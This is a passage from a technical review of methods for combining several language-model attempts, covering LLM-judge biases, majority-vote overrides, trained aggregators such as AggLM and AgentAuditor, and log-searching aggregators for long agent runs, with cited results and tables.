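Pairwise comparison seems to suit stronger judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested judges on RewardBench, which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it compared the two responses directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% compared with 74.2% for direct comparison. They attribute this difference to the greater capability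 a model needs to compare two texts at once.

### Training a model to write the final answer

Zhao and colleagues trained an aggregator, AggLM, that reads eight attempts, reasons about them and writes its own solution. In the prompt, they tell the model that any, all or none of the attempts may be correct, and instruct it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. So the model may copy an attempt or write a solution that differs from all of them.

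AggLM started as Qwen3-1.7B. The training used about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers and worked as follows:

1. Qwen3-1.7B made 128 attempts at each problem, and a program divided them into 16 sets of eight.
2. The program labelled a set *hard* if its most common answer was wrong and *easy* otherwise. It kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones, for a total of 446,220 examples.
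3. For each set, the aggregator wrote eight solutions. Each earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not, and the training made the rewarded solutions more likely.

The aggregator's score depended heavily on the mix of easy and hard sets in its training. Averaged over four competitions, the untrained aggregator scored 41.5%. Training on hard sets alone gave 41.7%, and training with every easy set included gave 43.0%. Adding easy sets equal to 5% to 50% of the number of hard sets gave between 45.7% and 46.5%. Zhao and colleagues reason that a model trained only on hard sets rarely earns a reward and so has little to learn from, while one trained mostly on easy sets gets too little practice at finding a correct answer in the minority.

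These are the results with eight attempts by Qwen3-1.7B:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Best-of-8 with a 72B reward model | 56.6% | 40.4% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Majority vote | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
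| Pass@8 | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

AggLM beat majority voting by three to five points on each competition, closing about a third of the average gap between voting and pass@8. Each competition has only 30 problems, but every figure averages over 16 sets of attempts per problem, so sampling luck has little effect. The reward model did badly despite being about 40 times larger, and weighting the votes by its scores did worse than a plain vote on all four competitions.

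Most of AggLM's advantage came from sets in which even the most common answer had few votes. When most attempts agreed, it was about as accurate as majority voting. Zhao and colleagues also used the same data to train Qwen3-1.7B to solve problems directly, and it hardly improved. The gain therefore came from learning to aggregate, not from extra math training.

Reading the attempts also takes less computation than solving the problem again. The aggregator wrote 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, about a third of what one new attempt took. On three of the four competitions, AggLM with eight attempts beat a vote over sixteen. The computation is low partly because the aggregator read only the written-up solutions, without the long reasoning behind them. Eight full attempts of over 10,000 tokens each would not have fitted into its prompt, which was limited to 16,384 tokens.

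AggLM and GenSelect both start from Qwen3-1.7B, but their untrained results are surprisingly far apart. On AIME 2024, the model gained 13 points over a single attempt when it wrote a solution after reading eight attempts, but only three when it named the best attempt. The two experiments used different samples, but the gap is too wide for that to fully explain it. Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that such a small model is so specialised in producing solutions that it handles unfamiliar instructions poorly. If so, much of their training may have taught the model the task's format rather than how to recognise good mathematics.

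A capable model can score lower by reading weak attempts than by solving the problems itself. With thinking mode switched off, Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at AIME 2024 had a pass@8 of 33%. AggLM scored 30% from these attempts, well above the 18% from voting, but the model it started from solves 51% of the problems on its own with thinking switched on. Similarly, the 8B selector in the GenSelect experiment scored 65.8% when choosing among the 1.7B model's attempts at AIME 2024, but 76.3% with a single attempt of its own. Reading attempts makes most sense when they are about as good as anything the reader could produce alone.

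When the attempts came from the larger Qwen3-8B, the 1.7B AggLM still beat majority voting on all four competitions, by about one point on the AIME sets and by eight and four points on the HMMT sets. A model can therefore improve the final answer by reading attempts that it couldn't have produced itself.

### Order, length and style

A model that reads all the attempts can also be influenced by things unrelated to correctness. The best measured is *position bias*, which means favouring an attempt because of its place in the prompt. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) showed four models 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good, with each pair in both orders. When forced to choose, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first translation 57% of the time, and Qwen3-Next-80B picked the second 54%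 of the time. The other two models showed almost no bias. Equal pairs leave the most room for this bias, so it probably has less effect when one translation is clearly better.

Allowing the judge to declare a tie removed most of the bias. When Gemini didn't declare a tie, it picked the first translation 220 times and the second 199 times. But its share of ties was sensitive to the instructions, ranging from 12% to 38% across three slightly different wordings.

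The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct attempt comes first and 60% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, both are right 54% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they conflict 42% of the time. Settling the conflicts by a coin toss gives 75% accuracy, the average of 90% and 60%. Swapping therefore removes the advantage of one position but doesn't make the judge more accurate overall. It does help show which verdicts to trust, because when the two agree, they are right 93% of the time. The conflicting pairs can then go to a better judge or get more comparisons.

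Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for longer ones, which Dadkhahi and colleagues list among the known biases of LLM judges. A judge may also favour text in its own style. This should matter little when all the attempts come from one model, since they share a style and benefit equally, but it could distort a choice among attempts by different models.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

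An LLM judge's verdict depends partly on chance, like any other output of a language model. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models each judge the same material three times with identical settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

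Human raters also disagree on this task. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.56 among Qwen's three runs and 0.48 among human raters. Some of the instability therefore comes from pairs with no clear winner.

Repeating the judgment and taking the majority helps a little. The next table comes from a task with a more definite answer, deciding whether a summary is consistent with its source article. Each score is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

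| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | One run without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off random sampling makes the judge return the same verdict every time, but it doesn't make that verdict more accurate, because it is still just one of the verdicts the judge could have given with sampling on. Taking the majority of three verdicts gained between 1 and 2.5 points.

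A majority also throws away information, since a verdict of five to four counts the same as one of nine to nothing. Dadkhahi and colleagues keep the counts. If a verdicts favour the first text and b the second, they measure the strength of the preference by

s = ½ · ln((a + 1)/(b + 1)),

which is 0.09 for five to four and 1.15 for nine to nothing. A similar formula measures how common ties are. A program then uses a small set of pairs with known labels to learn how these two numbers translate into the probabilities that the first text is better, that the second is better and that they are equal. This also corrects for a judge that calls ties too often or too rarely. In tests on translations and on a benchmark for reward models, the method beat majority voting and several other ways of combining verdicts. Measured against the consensus of several human raters, it did as well as individual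 raters or better.

If the software exposes the model's token probabilities, a single call can provide much of the same information. Suppose a judge scoring two attempts out of 9 gives the first a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and the second a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.3 and 6.7. Wang and colleagues found that the average worked better than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84% to 88%. On the 17% of pairs where the most likely scores were tied, the average was higher for the better response 72% of the time.

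These judges often gave worse scores when asked to write an explanation first, because the score then followed the one view in the explanation and no longer reflected the judge's uncertainty. None of the four models tested was a reasoning model, so this may not hold for newer judges.

None of these methods corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time. A panel of different models might, but only if the models' mistakes differ. Apollo Research's mixed panels did better than one model asked repeatedly, but Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent voters.

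### Judging work that is hard to check

A model reading attempts at a mathematics problem can redo a doubtful step. Much other work can't be checked this way, and even strong models can judge it poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

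The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the rest did no better than chance. Each model's margin of error is about ten points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models, but it does show a gap between them and the researchers. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The errors had at least two sources. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities changed most also tended to score worst, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. This supports the view that swapping the order removes a bias but doesn't improve a model's judgment. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.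 Without that question in the prompt, they did 17 points better on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

Those 18 pairs most closely resemble a choice among several attempts at one task, and Fable 5 seems to have been especially weak on them. It was right on 60% of pairs overall and 69% of the other 74, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 right. That is a very small sample, but such pairs were not unusually hard for people. When one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference, others agreed about as often on such pairs as on pairs from different questions.

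Seeing the proposals side by side hardly helped. Fable 5 scored 58% when it rated each proposal separately and 60% when it compared them directly. More reasoning improved its accuracy in direct comparison, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

Models do much better at research decisions when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight machine-learning problems, while a separate agent wrote the code and reported each result. To reach the same score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation for experiments as the best human expert. A model in that test can abandon a bad idea after an experiment fails, whereas a judge of proposals sees only the text.

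## When should the majority be overruled?

A model that reads the attempts can find a correct answer that the vote missed, but it can also reject a correct majority answer. Replacing the majority answer with a different one is an *override*. It is a *rescue* if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one and a *regression* if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Other overrides swap one wrong answer for another and leave accuracy unchanged. With R rescues and D regressions on N questions, accuracy changes by

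(R − D)/N.

The change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between R and D. On 1,000 questions, a method with 30 rescues and 5 regressions gains 2.5 points, and so does one with 130 rescues and 105 regressions. The second method is much riskier because its gain would disappear if regressions were a quarter more common on new questions, whereas the first method's gain would disappear only if they were six times as common.

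Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested majority voting on 150 questions from mathematics competitions held in 2025 and 2026. They used three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. For each model and question, they took a majority vote over 16 attempts. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one attempt was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was therefore among the attempts only 43% of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

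### How many correct votes a selector can afford to spoil

Out of 1,000 such cases, the majority vote is right in 784. In another 93 the vote is wrong but at least one attempt is correct, and in the remaining 123 no attempt is correct, so no selector can help. A selector that corrects half of the 93 gains about 47 cases, so to improve on the vote it must replace fewer than 47 of the 784 correct answers with wrong ones, or about 6%. Even a selector that corrected all 93 would lose its entire gain if it replaced about 12% of the correct answers with wrong ones.

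In general, let V be the accuracy of the vote and C the share of cases with at least one correct attempt. A selector that rescues a share r of the rescuable cases and spoils a share s of the correct votes improves accuracy only if

s < r · (C − V)/V.

A judge that found the correct answer 80% of the time, whether or not the majority supported it, would lower accuracy from 78.4% to 70.2%. It would correct the majority's answer in 74 cases but replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one in 157.

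A selector can't spoil a unanimous vote, so the limit is less strict for the votes in dispute. If half of the correct votes were unanimous, a selector that rescued half of the 93 could spoil up to 12% of the correct votes that were not unanimous.

### More reasoning, programs or another model

Ma and Zhang's own override methods produce new answers, so they can succeed even when all 16 attempts are wrong. Each method collects eight further responses and overrides the vote only if at least five, six, seven or all eight agree on the same different answer. The responses come from one of three sources:

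- The same model reasons about the question again.
- The same model writes programs that compute the answer, and a computer runs them.
- A second model, the helper, reasons about the question.

The table gives results per 100 cases. Some of the rescue and regression counts are worked out from the published override rates.

| Source of the eight responses | Rescues (5 of 8 agree) | Regressions (5 of 8 agree) | Net, 5 of 8 | Net, 6 of 8 | Net, 7 of 8 | Net, 8 of 8 |
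|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.1 | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, programs | 2.8 | 0.7 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | 9.0 | 0.4 | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model changed almost nothing. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new responses repeated the wrong answer in 31% of cases, and no answer got five votes in 60%. Programs repeated the wrong answer in only 11% of cases and overrode it in 20%. Their main weakness was that many crashed, ran out of time or gave no usable answer.

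The benefit may come from running the programs. In an earlier evaluation with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang either ran a set of programs or asked the model to predict their outputs. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to no overrides. But the overrides covered only five different questions, and Ma and Zhang don't claim to have isolated the cause.

Requiring more agreement makes overrides rarer, but not always more reliable. For programs, raising the requirement from five agreeing responses to six removed every observed regression and lost few rescues. For more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven responses had to agree, but 54% were when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides came from only five questions, so the drop could easily be chance.

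### The stronger model on its own

The large gain from a more accurate helper raises the question of why anyone would start with the weaker model. This table compares the combination, with five of eight responses required to agree, with a plain vote by the helper:

| Base model and helper | Base alone, 16 attempts | Combined | Helper alone, same 8 responses | Helper alone, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
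| R1-8B and gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 76.7% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| R1-8B and Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 84.2% |

In the first two rows, combining R1-8B's 16 attempts with the helper's eight responses gave a slightly lower score than the eight responses alone. This is because the weaker model's answer stands whenever fewer than five of the helper's responses agree, even if the helper's most common answer is correct. The third combination scored higher than its helper alone, but the difference was within the margin of error, and stricter thresholds reduced it. Ma and Zhang conclude that people should try a more accurate model before adding overrides to a weaker one. Their evidence covers three models and one subject.

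### Keeping the vote as the default

In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) tried many ways to correct a majority vote over 24 attempts using only the model that had made them. Most did more harm than good. In one trial on GSM8K, a model judged summaries of the competing answers and overrode the vote 42 times, correcting a wrong answer 7 times and replacing a correct one with a wrong one 29 times. The vote was already right about 94.5% of the time, and a correct answer was among the five most common about 98.3% of the time. By the formula above, a selector that corrected half of the wrong votes it could fix could spoil only 2% of the correct votes before lowering overall accuracy.

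The method that worked treats the vote as evidence that new evidence has to outweigh. It considers only the two most common answers. The model first solves the question again after stating how it interprets it. It then makes a few more attempts, each starting from an interpretation behind one of the two answers. For each source of evidence, a program computes

ln((count for the runner-up + 1)/(count for the leader + 1)),

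reduces the two new terms if many responses gave some third answer, and adds everything up. It overrides the vote only if the total is positive.

In one example, the original vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer, which gives −1.34. The restated attempts favoured the runner-up by 13 to 8, which adds about 0.39, and the guided attempts favoured it by 4 to 0, which adds 1.61. The total is 0.66, so the method switched to the runner-up, which was correct.

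Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the method overruled the majority 168 times. It corrected a wrong answer in 78 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 35, for a net gain of 43 correct answers on about 6,300 questions, or 0.7 percentage points. It did not lower accuracy on any of the nine combinations, but it needed about 28 extra responses per question, and the plain majority vote it was compared with used less computation.

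A checker's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it should overrule a vote, because overrides matter only on disputed questions. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026) replaced one of seven votes with a checker's verdict, which can change the outcome only when a single vote decides it. One checker of programs was right 87% of the time overall but only 36% on those close votes, of which there were just 14. Another checker, on mathematics, was right 86% of the time both overall and on close votes.

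Shu's votes recorded whether each attempt was correct, information a real system wouldn't have. When Shu repeated the mathematics experiments with ordinary votes for answers, the strong checker still helped and a weak one did almost no harm. A weak checker's wrong answer often matches no other vote, so it rarely wins.

It also matters whether the checker is the model that produced the attempts. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) varied the checker while keeping the attempts, prompt and decision rule the same. Models judged their own derivations sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, and self-checking lowered accuracy overall.

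### AgentAuditor: comparing attempts where they part

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present a method called AgentAuditor that makes a judge compare short passages instead of whole solutions. It works as follows:

1. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar embeddings. The result is a tree, in which agents share a path for as long as they reason alike.
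2. At each fork, a model called the auditor sees the last shared steps and the next few steps of each branch. It picks the branch with the sounder reasoning.
3. The auditor continues along that branch until it reaches an answer. It can keep several branches open, so that one early mistake doesn't rule out the correct answer.

In one example, three agents had to work out how many pizzas to buy. One added cheese slices to pepperoni slices, although the two kinds of pizza were cut into different numbers of slices. Another counted an extra guest. The auditor rejected both branches at the point where they went wrong and returned the third agent's correct answer.

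The auditor also sees how many agents support each branch, so it could simply favor the most popular one. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on forks where one branch led to the correct answer and another to a wrong one, balancing the examples so that a branch's popularity didn't indicate whether it was correct.

The main comparison used systems of three small-model agents that exchanged messages before answering. Across four such systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor scored an average of 3.2 points higher than a majority vote. An ordinary LLM judge scored lower than the vote in three of the four systems. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the judge, because it read only the passages around each fork.

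On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, AgentAuditor raised accuracy with three independent agents from 29.8% for the majority vote to 34.2%, while an ordinary judge reached 30.5%. AgentAuditor overrode the vote on about 30% of all questions. Only about a quarter of these overrides corrected a wrong answer, but accuracy still rose because most of the others replaced one wrong answer with another. Per 100 questions, roughly 8 overrides corrected a wrong answer and 3 replaced a correct one with a wrong one. In 83% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the three agents had the correct answer.

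Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K allow a rough comparison between AgentAuditor and a stronger model working alone, though the study was not designed for it. The best system of 3-billion-parameter Llama agents reached 79.8% with AgentAuditor, while a single answer from a Qwen model of the same size scored 83.4%. Qwen agents of that size reached 88.9% with AgentAuditor, while a single answer from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 90.9%. AgentAuditor's advantage over a vote also shrank with better models, from 3 or 4 points for the Llama agents to less than one point for the larger Qwen agents.

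### Minority Sentinel: learning from the debate

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small statistical model that doesn't read text to decide whether to overrule the majority. In its experiments, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first independently and then in two rounds of debate. The final vote was right 74.3% of the time. It was split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority answer was right on 175 of these.

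A program extracts 22 numbers from each debate. Ten describe how the agents argued, for example how often they endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept its position. Four describe the votes, and eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning on each side. A set of decision trees, trained on debates with known answers, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the minority is right. The system overrides the vote if this probability exceeds a threshold.

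| Method | Rescues | Wrong overrides | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The break-even formula explains why GPT-4o did badly even though it found more of the correct minorities than Minority Sentinel. With 175 cases to rescue and 511 to spoil, a method that rescues 40% can spoil at most 14% without lowering overall accuracy, but GPT-4o spoiled 18%. Minority Sentinel rescued only 22% but spoiled less than 2%.

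GPT-4o may have done better than its result suggests. He et al. count every split as a win for either the majority or the minority, but on multiple-choice questions both sides can be wrong. If more than 24 of GPT-4o's 94 wrong overrides replaced one wrong answer with another, its overrides raised accuracy overall.

Minority Sentinel's gain is probably overstated. The paper chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same questions on which it measured the gain, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points, and even that threshold was the best one in hindsight. The method also needs labelled debates for training. The paper doesn't compare it with a stronger model answering alone or with the best of the three debaters alone. The comparison with the best debater matters because a vote among unequal models often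 scores below the best of them, as Chen found with groups of three.

### When a judge beats the vote

In a much larger test, an LLM judge did beat the vote. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on the same 81,390 sets of eight attempts, drawn from five benchmarks. The majority vote scored 63.8% and the judge's first choice scored 69.0%. A weighted vote, which gave more weight to attempts the judge ranked higher, scored 70.9%.

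The judge's advantage over the majority vote depended on how often the model was right. On questions where more than five eighths, but not all, of the collected attempts were correct, the judge's first choice scored 3.2 points below the vote. Where correct attempts were less common, it scored 6 to 8 points above. The advantage also shrank as the number of attempts grew, from 13.5 points with two attempts to zero with sixteen.

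The majority vote was unusually easy to beat in this experiment. A single attempt was right only 42.5% of the time, so there were many wrong majority answers to correct and fewer right ones to overturn. To vary the model's reasoning, the prompts also asked it to consider a different answer option on each attempt, which may have drawn votes away from the correct answer.

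## How can long agent runs be combined?

An agent's attempt at a research question often ends in a report or a list, and an ordinary vote can't combine these. When attempts disagree, the evidence that would settle the disagreement may be a single search result in the middle of a log of hundreds of steps.

The logs can also be too long to read together. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran agents on BrowseComp, a set of factual questions that require a lot of web browsing. Attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, averaged 71 turns and 65,000 tokens. Eight such logs come to about 520,000 tokens, four times the 128,000-token *context window*, the most text the models in this experiment could handle at once. Logs for some tasks are much shorter. On a set of medical questions, eight logs by a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B,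 averaged 97,000 tokens in total and would usually have fitted.

### What the aggregator gets to read

Lee and colleagues compare three kinds of input for an aggregator:

- **Final answers.** The aggregator reads what each attempt returned, including any short explanation, but none of the search results behind it.
- **Summaries.** A model condenses each log into a report, and the aggregator reads the reports. With eight attempts this takes eight extra calls, each of which has to process a whole log, and the aggregator never sees anything that a summary leaves out.
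- **Log search.** The aggregator is itself an agent, and its tools search the full logs. It reads only the parts it asks for.

Their own system, *AggAgent*, uses log search. It has four tools:

- *get_solution* returns the final answer of one attempt or of all of them.
- *search_trajectory* looks for a phrase in one log and returns the steps whose wording matches best. The aggregator can limit the search to tool outputs, leaving out the agent's own reasoning.
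- *get_segment* returns up to five consecutive steps in full.
- *finish* submits the final answer with an explanation of how the aggregator reached it.

A typical run goes as follows:

1. The aggregator receives the question and a few statistics on each attempt, such as its length and the tools it used. The prompt contains no text from the logs.
2. It reads all the final answers and notes where they disagree.
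3. It searches individual logs for the disputed claims.
4. Where a matching step isn't clear on its own, it reads the steps around it.
5. It writes a new answer and submits it.

Suppose five attempts date the opening of a museum to 1931 and three date it to 1934. An aggregator that searches the logs for "opened" might find that the five relied on a page that gives 1931 as the start of building work, while another log contains a newspaper report of the opening ceremony in 1934. The aggregator can then return 1934, against the majority.

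The instructions encourage this by telling it to treat tool outputs as fact and an agent's reasoning as interpretation, and to give one clear tool output more weight than many attempts without such support. This is a sensible rule for catching misread pages, but it doesn't help when the page itself is wrong.

### Six benchmarks, three models

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on six benchmarks, with 100 to 155 questions from each. Three require a single short answer: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus (similar questions, but with a fixed collection of documents instead of the web) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many subjects). DeepSearchQA requires a complete list. HealthBench-Hard and ResearchRubrics require long responses, which an LLM judge scores against a list of criteria.

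Each model made eight attempts per question, and the same model then served as the aggregator. These are the average scores over the six benchmarks:

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Attempt with the fewest tool calls | 34.7 | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| Best-of-8 by stated confidence | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
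| Aggregator with summaries | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
| Aggregator with final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| Aggregator with log search (AggAgent) | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Best of the eight attempts, in hindsight | 56.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

The averages for voting are misleadingly low because voting was only possible on the three benchmarks with short answers, and Lee and colleagues used the score of a single attempt for the other three. On the short-answer benchmarks, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 33.8 with one attempt, 39.5 with voting and 50.3 with best-of-8. It averaged 52.3 with an aggregator that used final answers, 53.6 with one that used summaries and 54.9 with one that used log search. Voting still scored lowest of the methods that combine attempts, but log search beat the other two aggregators by only one to three points.

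Best-of-8 here used no trained scorer and returned the attempt in which the model had stated the highest confidence. On BrowseComp, this raised GLM's score from 27.4 to 51.3, while voting raised it only to 32.7. Wrong answers on that benchmark usually came with lower confidence, perhaps because an agent that never finds the decisive page has little to base an answer on. On the two benchmarks with long responses, stated confidence barely correlated with quality, and choosing by it gained GLM about one point or less. A trained reward model might have done better.

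With GLM, about two thirds of log search's lead over final answers comes from the long responses. On HealthBench-Hard, GLM scored 8.7 with a single attempt, 7.4 with summaries, 15.7 with final answers and 28.0 with log search. Lee and colleagues think summaries lose the detail and coherence that a long response needs.

Some of this lead may be due to the instructions rather than the logs. AggAgent had a special prompt for long responses, with an instruction to include every important aspect covered by any attempt, whereas the other two aggregators used a prompt from earlier work. With only two attempts, AggAgent scored 24.5 on HealthBench-Hard, while the better of the two attempts averaged 21.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting the response, and six more attempts added only 3.5 points.

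Small differences on a single benchmark mean little. On BrowseComp, GLM's 56.0 with log search and 55.3 with summaries are one question apart.

Searching the logs adds little cost. With eight attempts, aggregating final answers added 3.7% to the cost of the attempts, log search added 5.7% and summaries added 41%. For Qwen3.5-122B, the attempts cost about 32 cents per question, and the three methods added 1.4, 2.2 and 14 cents. The cost of log search hardly depends on the number of attempts (2.0 cents with two, 2.2 with eight), because the aggregator's context window limits how much it can read.

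### What makes log search work

Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which a program searches the logs once and fills the prompt of a non-agent aggregator with the best-matching passages and the final answers. With GLM, this scored 43.7 to 44.5, depending on the search method, compared with 47.9 for AggAgent. With Qwen, it scored slightly lower than using the final answers alone. A single search leaves no way to follow up on disagreements that only become apparent from its results.

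The type of search inside AggAgent made less difference. Matching by embeddings was no better overall than matching words, possibly because the aggregator usually looks for an exact name, date or phrase.

Many commercial models don't show their full reasoning, so an aggregator might have only the tool calls and their outputs. Hiding the reasoning lowered the average from 47.9 to 45.1 for GLM and from 55.8 to 54.6 for Qwen, and left MiniMax at 57.3. All three still did better than with any other method. Most of the useful evidence was therefore in the tool outputs.

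Lee and colleagues also tested a version of AggAgent that selects an attempt instead of writing a new answer. It was competitive on some of the search benchmarks, where an attempt is usually either right or wrong. It did much worse on long responses, because each attempt covers some points well and others badly, and selection has to take one attempt as a whole.

A stronger aggregator, MiniMax-M2.5, improved results only modestly when it read GLM's eight attempts. The average rose from 47.9 to 48.6 with log search, and rose more with final answers (42.6 to 45.0) and summaries (41.2 to 45.3). On BrowseComp-Plus, MiniMax with log search answered 109 of the 150 questions correctly, but at least one attempt was right on only 108, so MiniMax must have correctly answered at least one question that all eight attempts got wrong.

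Lee and colleagues suggest using weaker models for the attempts and a stronger one to combine them, but in this case their own results were better and cheaper when the stronger model did both. Two attempts by MiniMax, combined by MiniMax with log search, scored 50.7 and cost about 9 cents per question. Eight attempts by GLM, the weaker model, cost about 22 cents before any aggregation, partly because GLM made more searches, and combining them gave a score two points lower. As with overriding a weak model's vote, it is worth first checking how well the stronger model does with its own attempts.

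Improving the attempts themselves also helps. About 15% of Qwen's original attempts at BrowseComp ran out of context, and another 15% ran out of tool calls. Letting the agent discard old material when its context was full raised the score of a single attempt from 40.3 to 46.5 and the score with log search from 62.7 to 68.0.

AggAgent still falls well short of the best attempt on some tasks. With MiniMax, it got 65.3% of the DeepSearchQA questions right, while at least one attempt was right on 82.7%. Lee and colleagues examined 19 HLE cases in which AggAgent failed although an attempt had succeeded. It failed to find the decisive passage in only 2 of them. In 13, it found the right evidence but misread or ignored it, so better search tools would not have helped.

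### An aggregator that can search again

AggAgent can only read what the attempts have already found, so if none of them opened the right page, it can't search for that page. *KARL*, a search agent built by the software company Databricks, has an aggregator that receives the final answers without the logs. This aggregator can make new searches before it answers, using the same search tool as the attempts.

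Databricks trained KARL by reinforcement learning and tested it on six benchmarks, which range from finding a single name to writing medical reports. According to *KARL* (2026), the average score rose from 58.9 with one attempt to 64.1 with three, 67.5 with ten and 68.1 with twenty. Gains became small beyond about fifteen attempts. *KARL* suggests this is because extra attempts rarely contain anything new by then and the aggregator's prompt gets long.

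The improvement was largest on questions whose answers consist of many separate facts. In PMBench, a benchmark of questions about a company's internal notes, a complete answer contains about ten facts on average. KARL scored 35.7 on it with one attempt and 49.0 with twenty. When the aggregator combined five attempts, its answer was better than each of the five 23.7% of the time. This is not very surprising, because joining two incomplete lists often produces a more complete one. On questions about software documentation, using twenty attempts instead of one raised the score by only three points.

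The new searches may not account for much of this. The aggregator took between 1.3 and 3.7 turns on average, depending on the benchmark, including the turn in which it wrote the answer. Where the average was 1.3, it must usually have answered without searching.

For BrowseComp-Plus, where answers are short enough to count, Databricks also tried a weighted vote. A small model learned to predict, from an unfinished log, whether the attempt would end in a correct answer. The system used this scorer in two places:

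1. At each step of an attempt, the agent wrote two possible continuations, and a program kept the one with the higher score.
2. After all the attempts had finished, the scores served as weights in the vote.

With 17 attempts, the weighted vote reached 70.4%, compared with 69.5% for the aggregator with 20, a difference of about two of the 230 questions. The weighted vote also did better than a plain vote or best-of-k on the same attempts. The comparison with the aggregator isn't a fair test of voting, because the voting system used a version of KARL trained only for this benchmark, and its scorer had already improved the attempts before the vote. The voting system also needs examples with known answers to train its scorer, while the aggregator worked on all six benchmarks.

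### Pooling investigations

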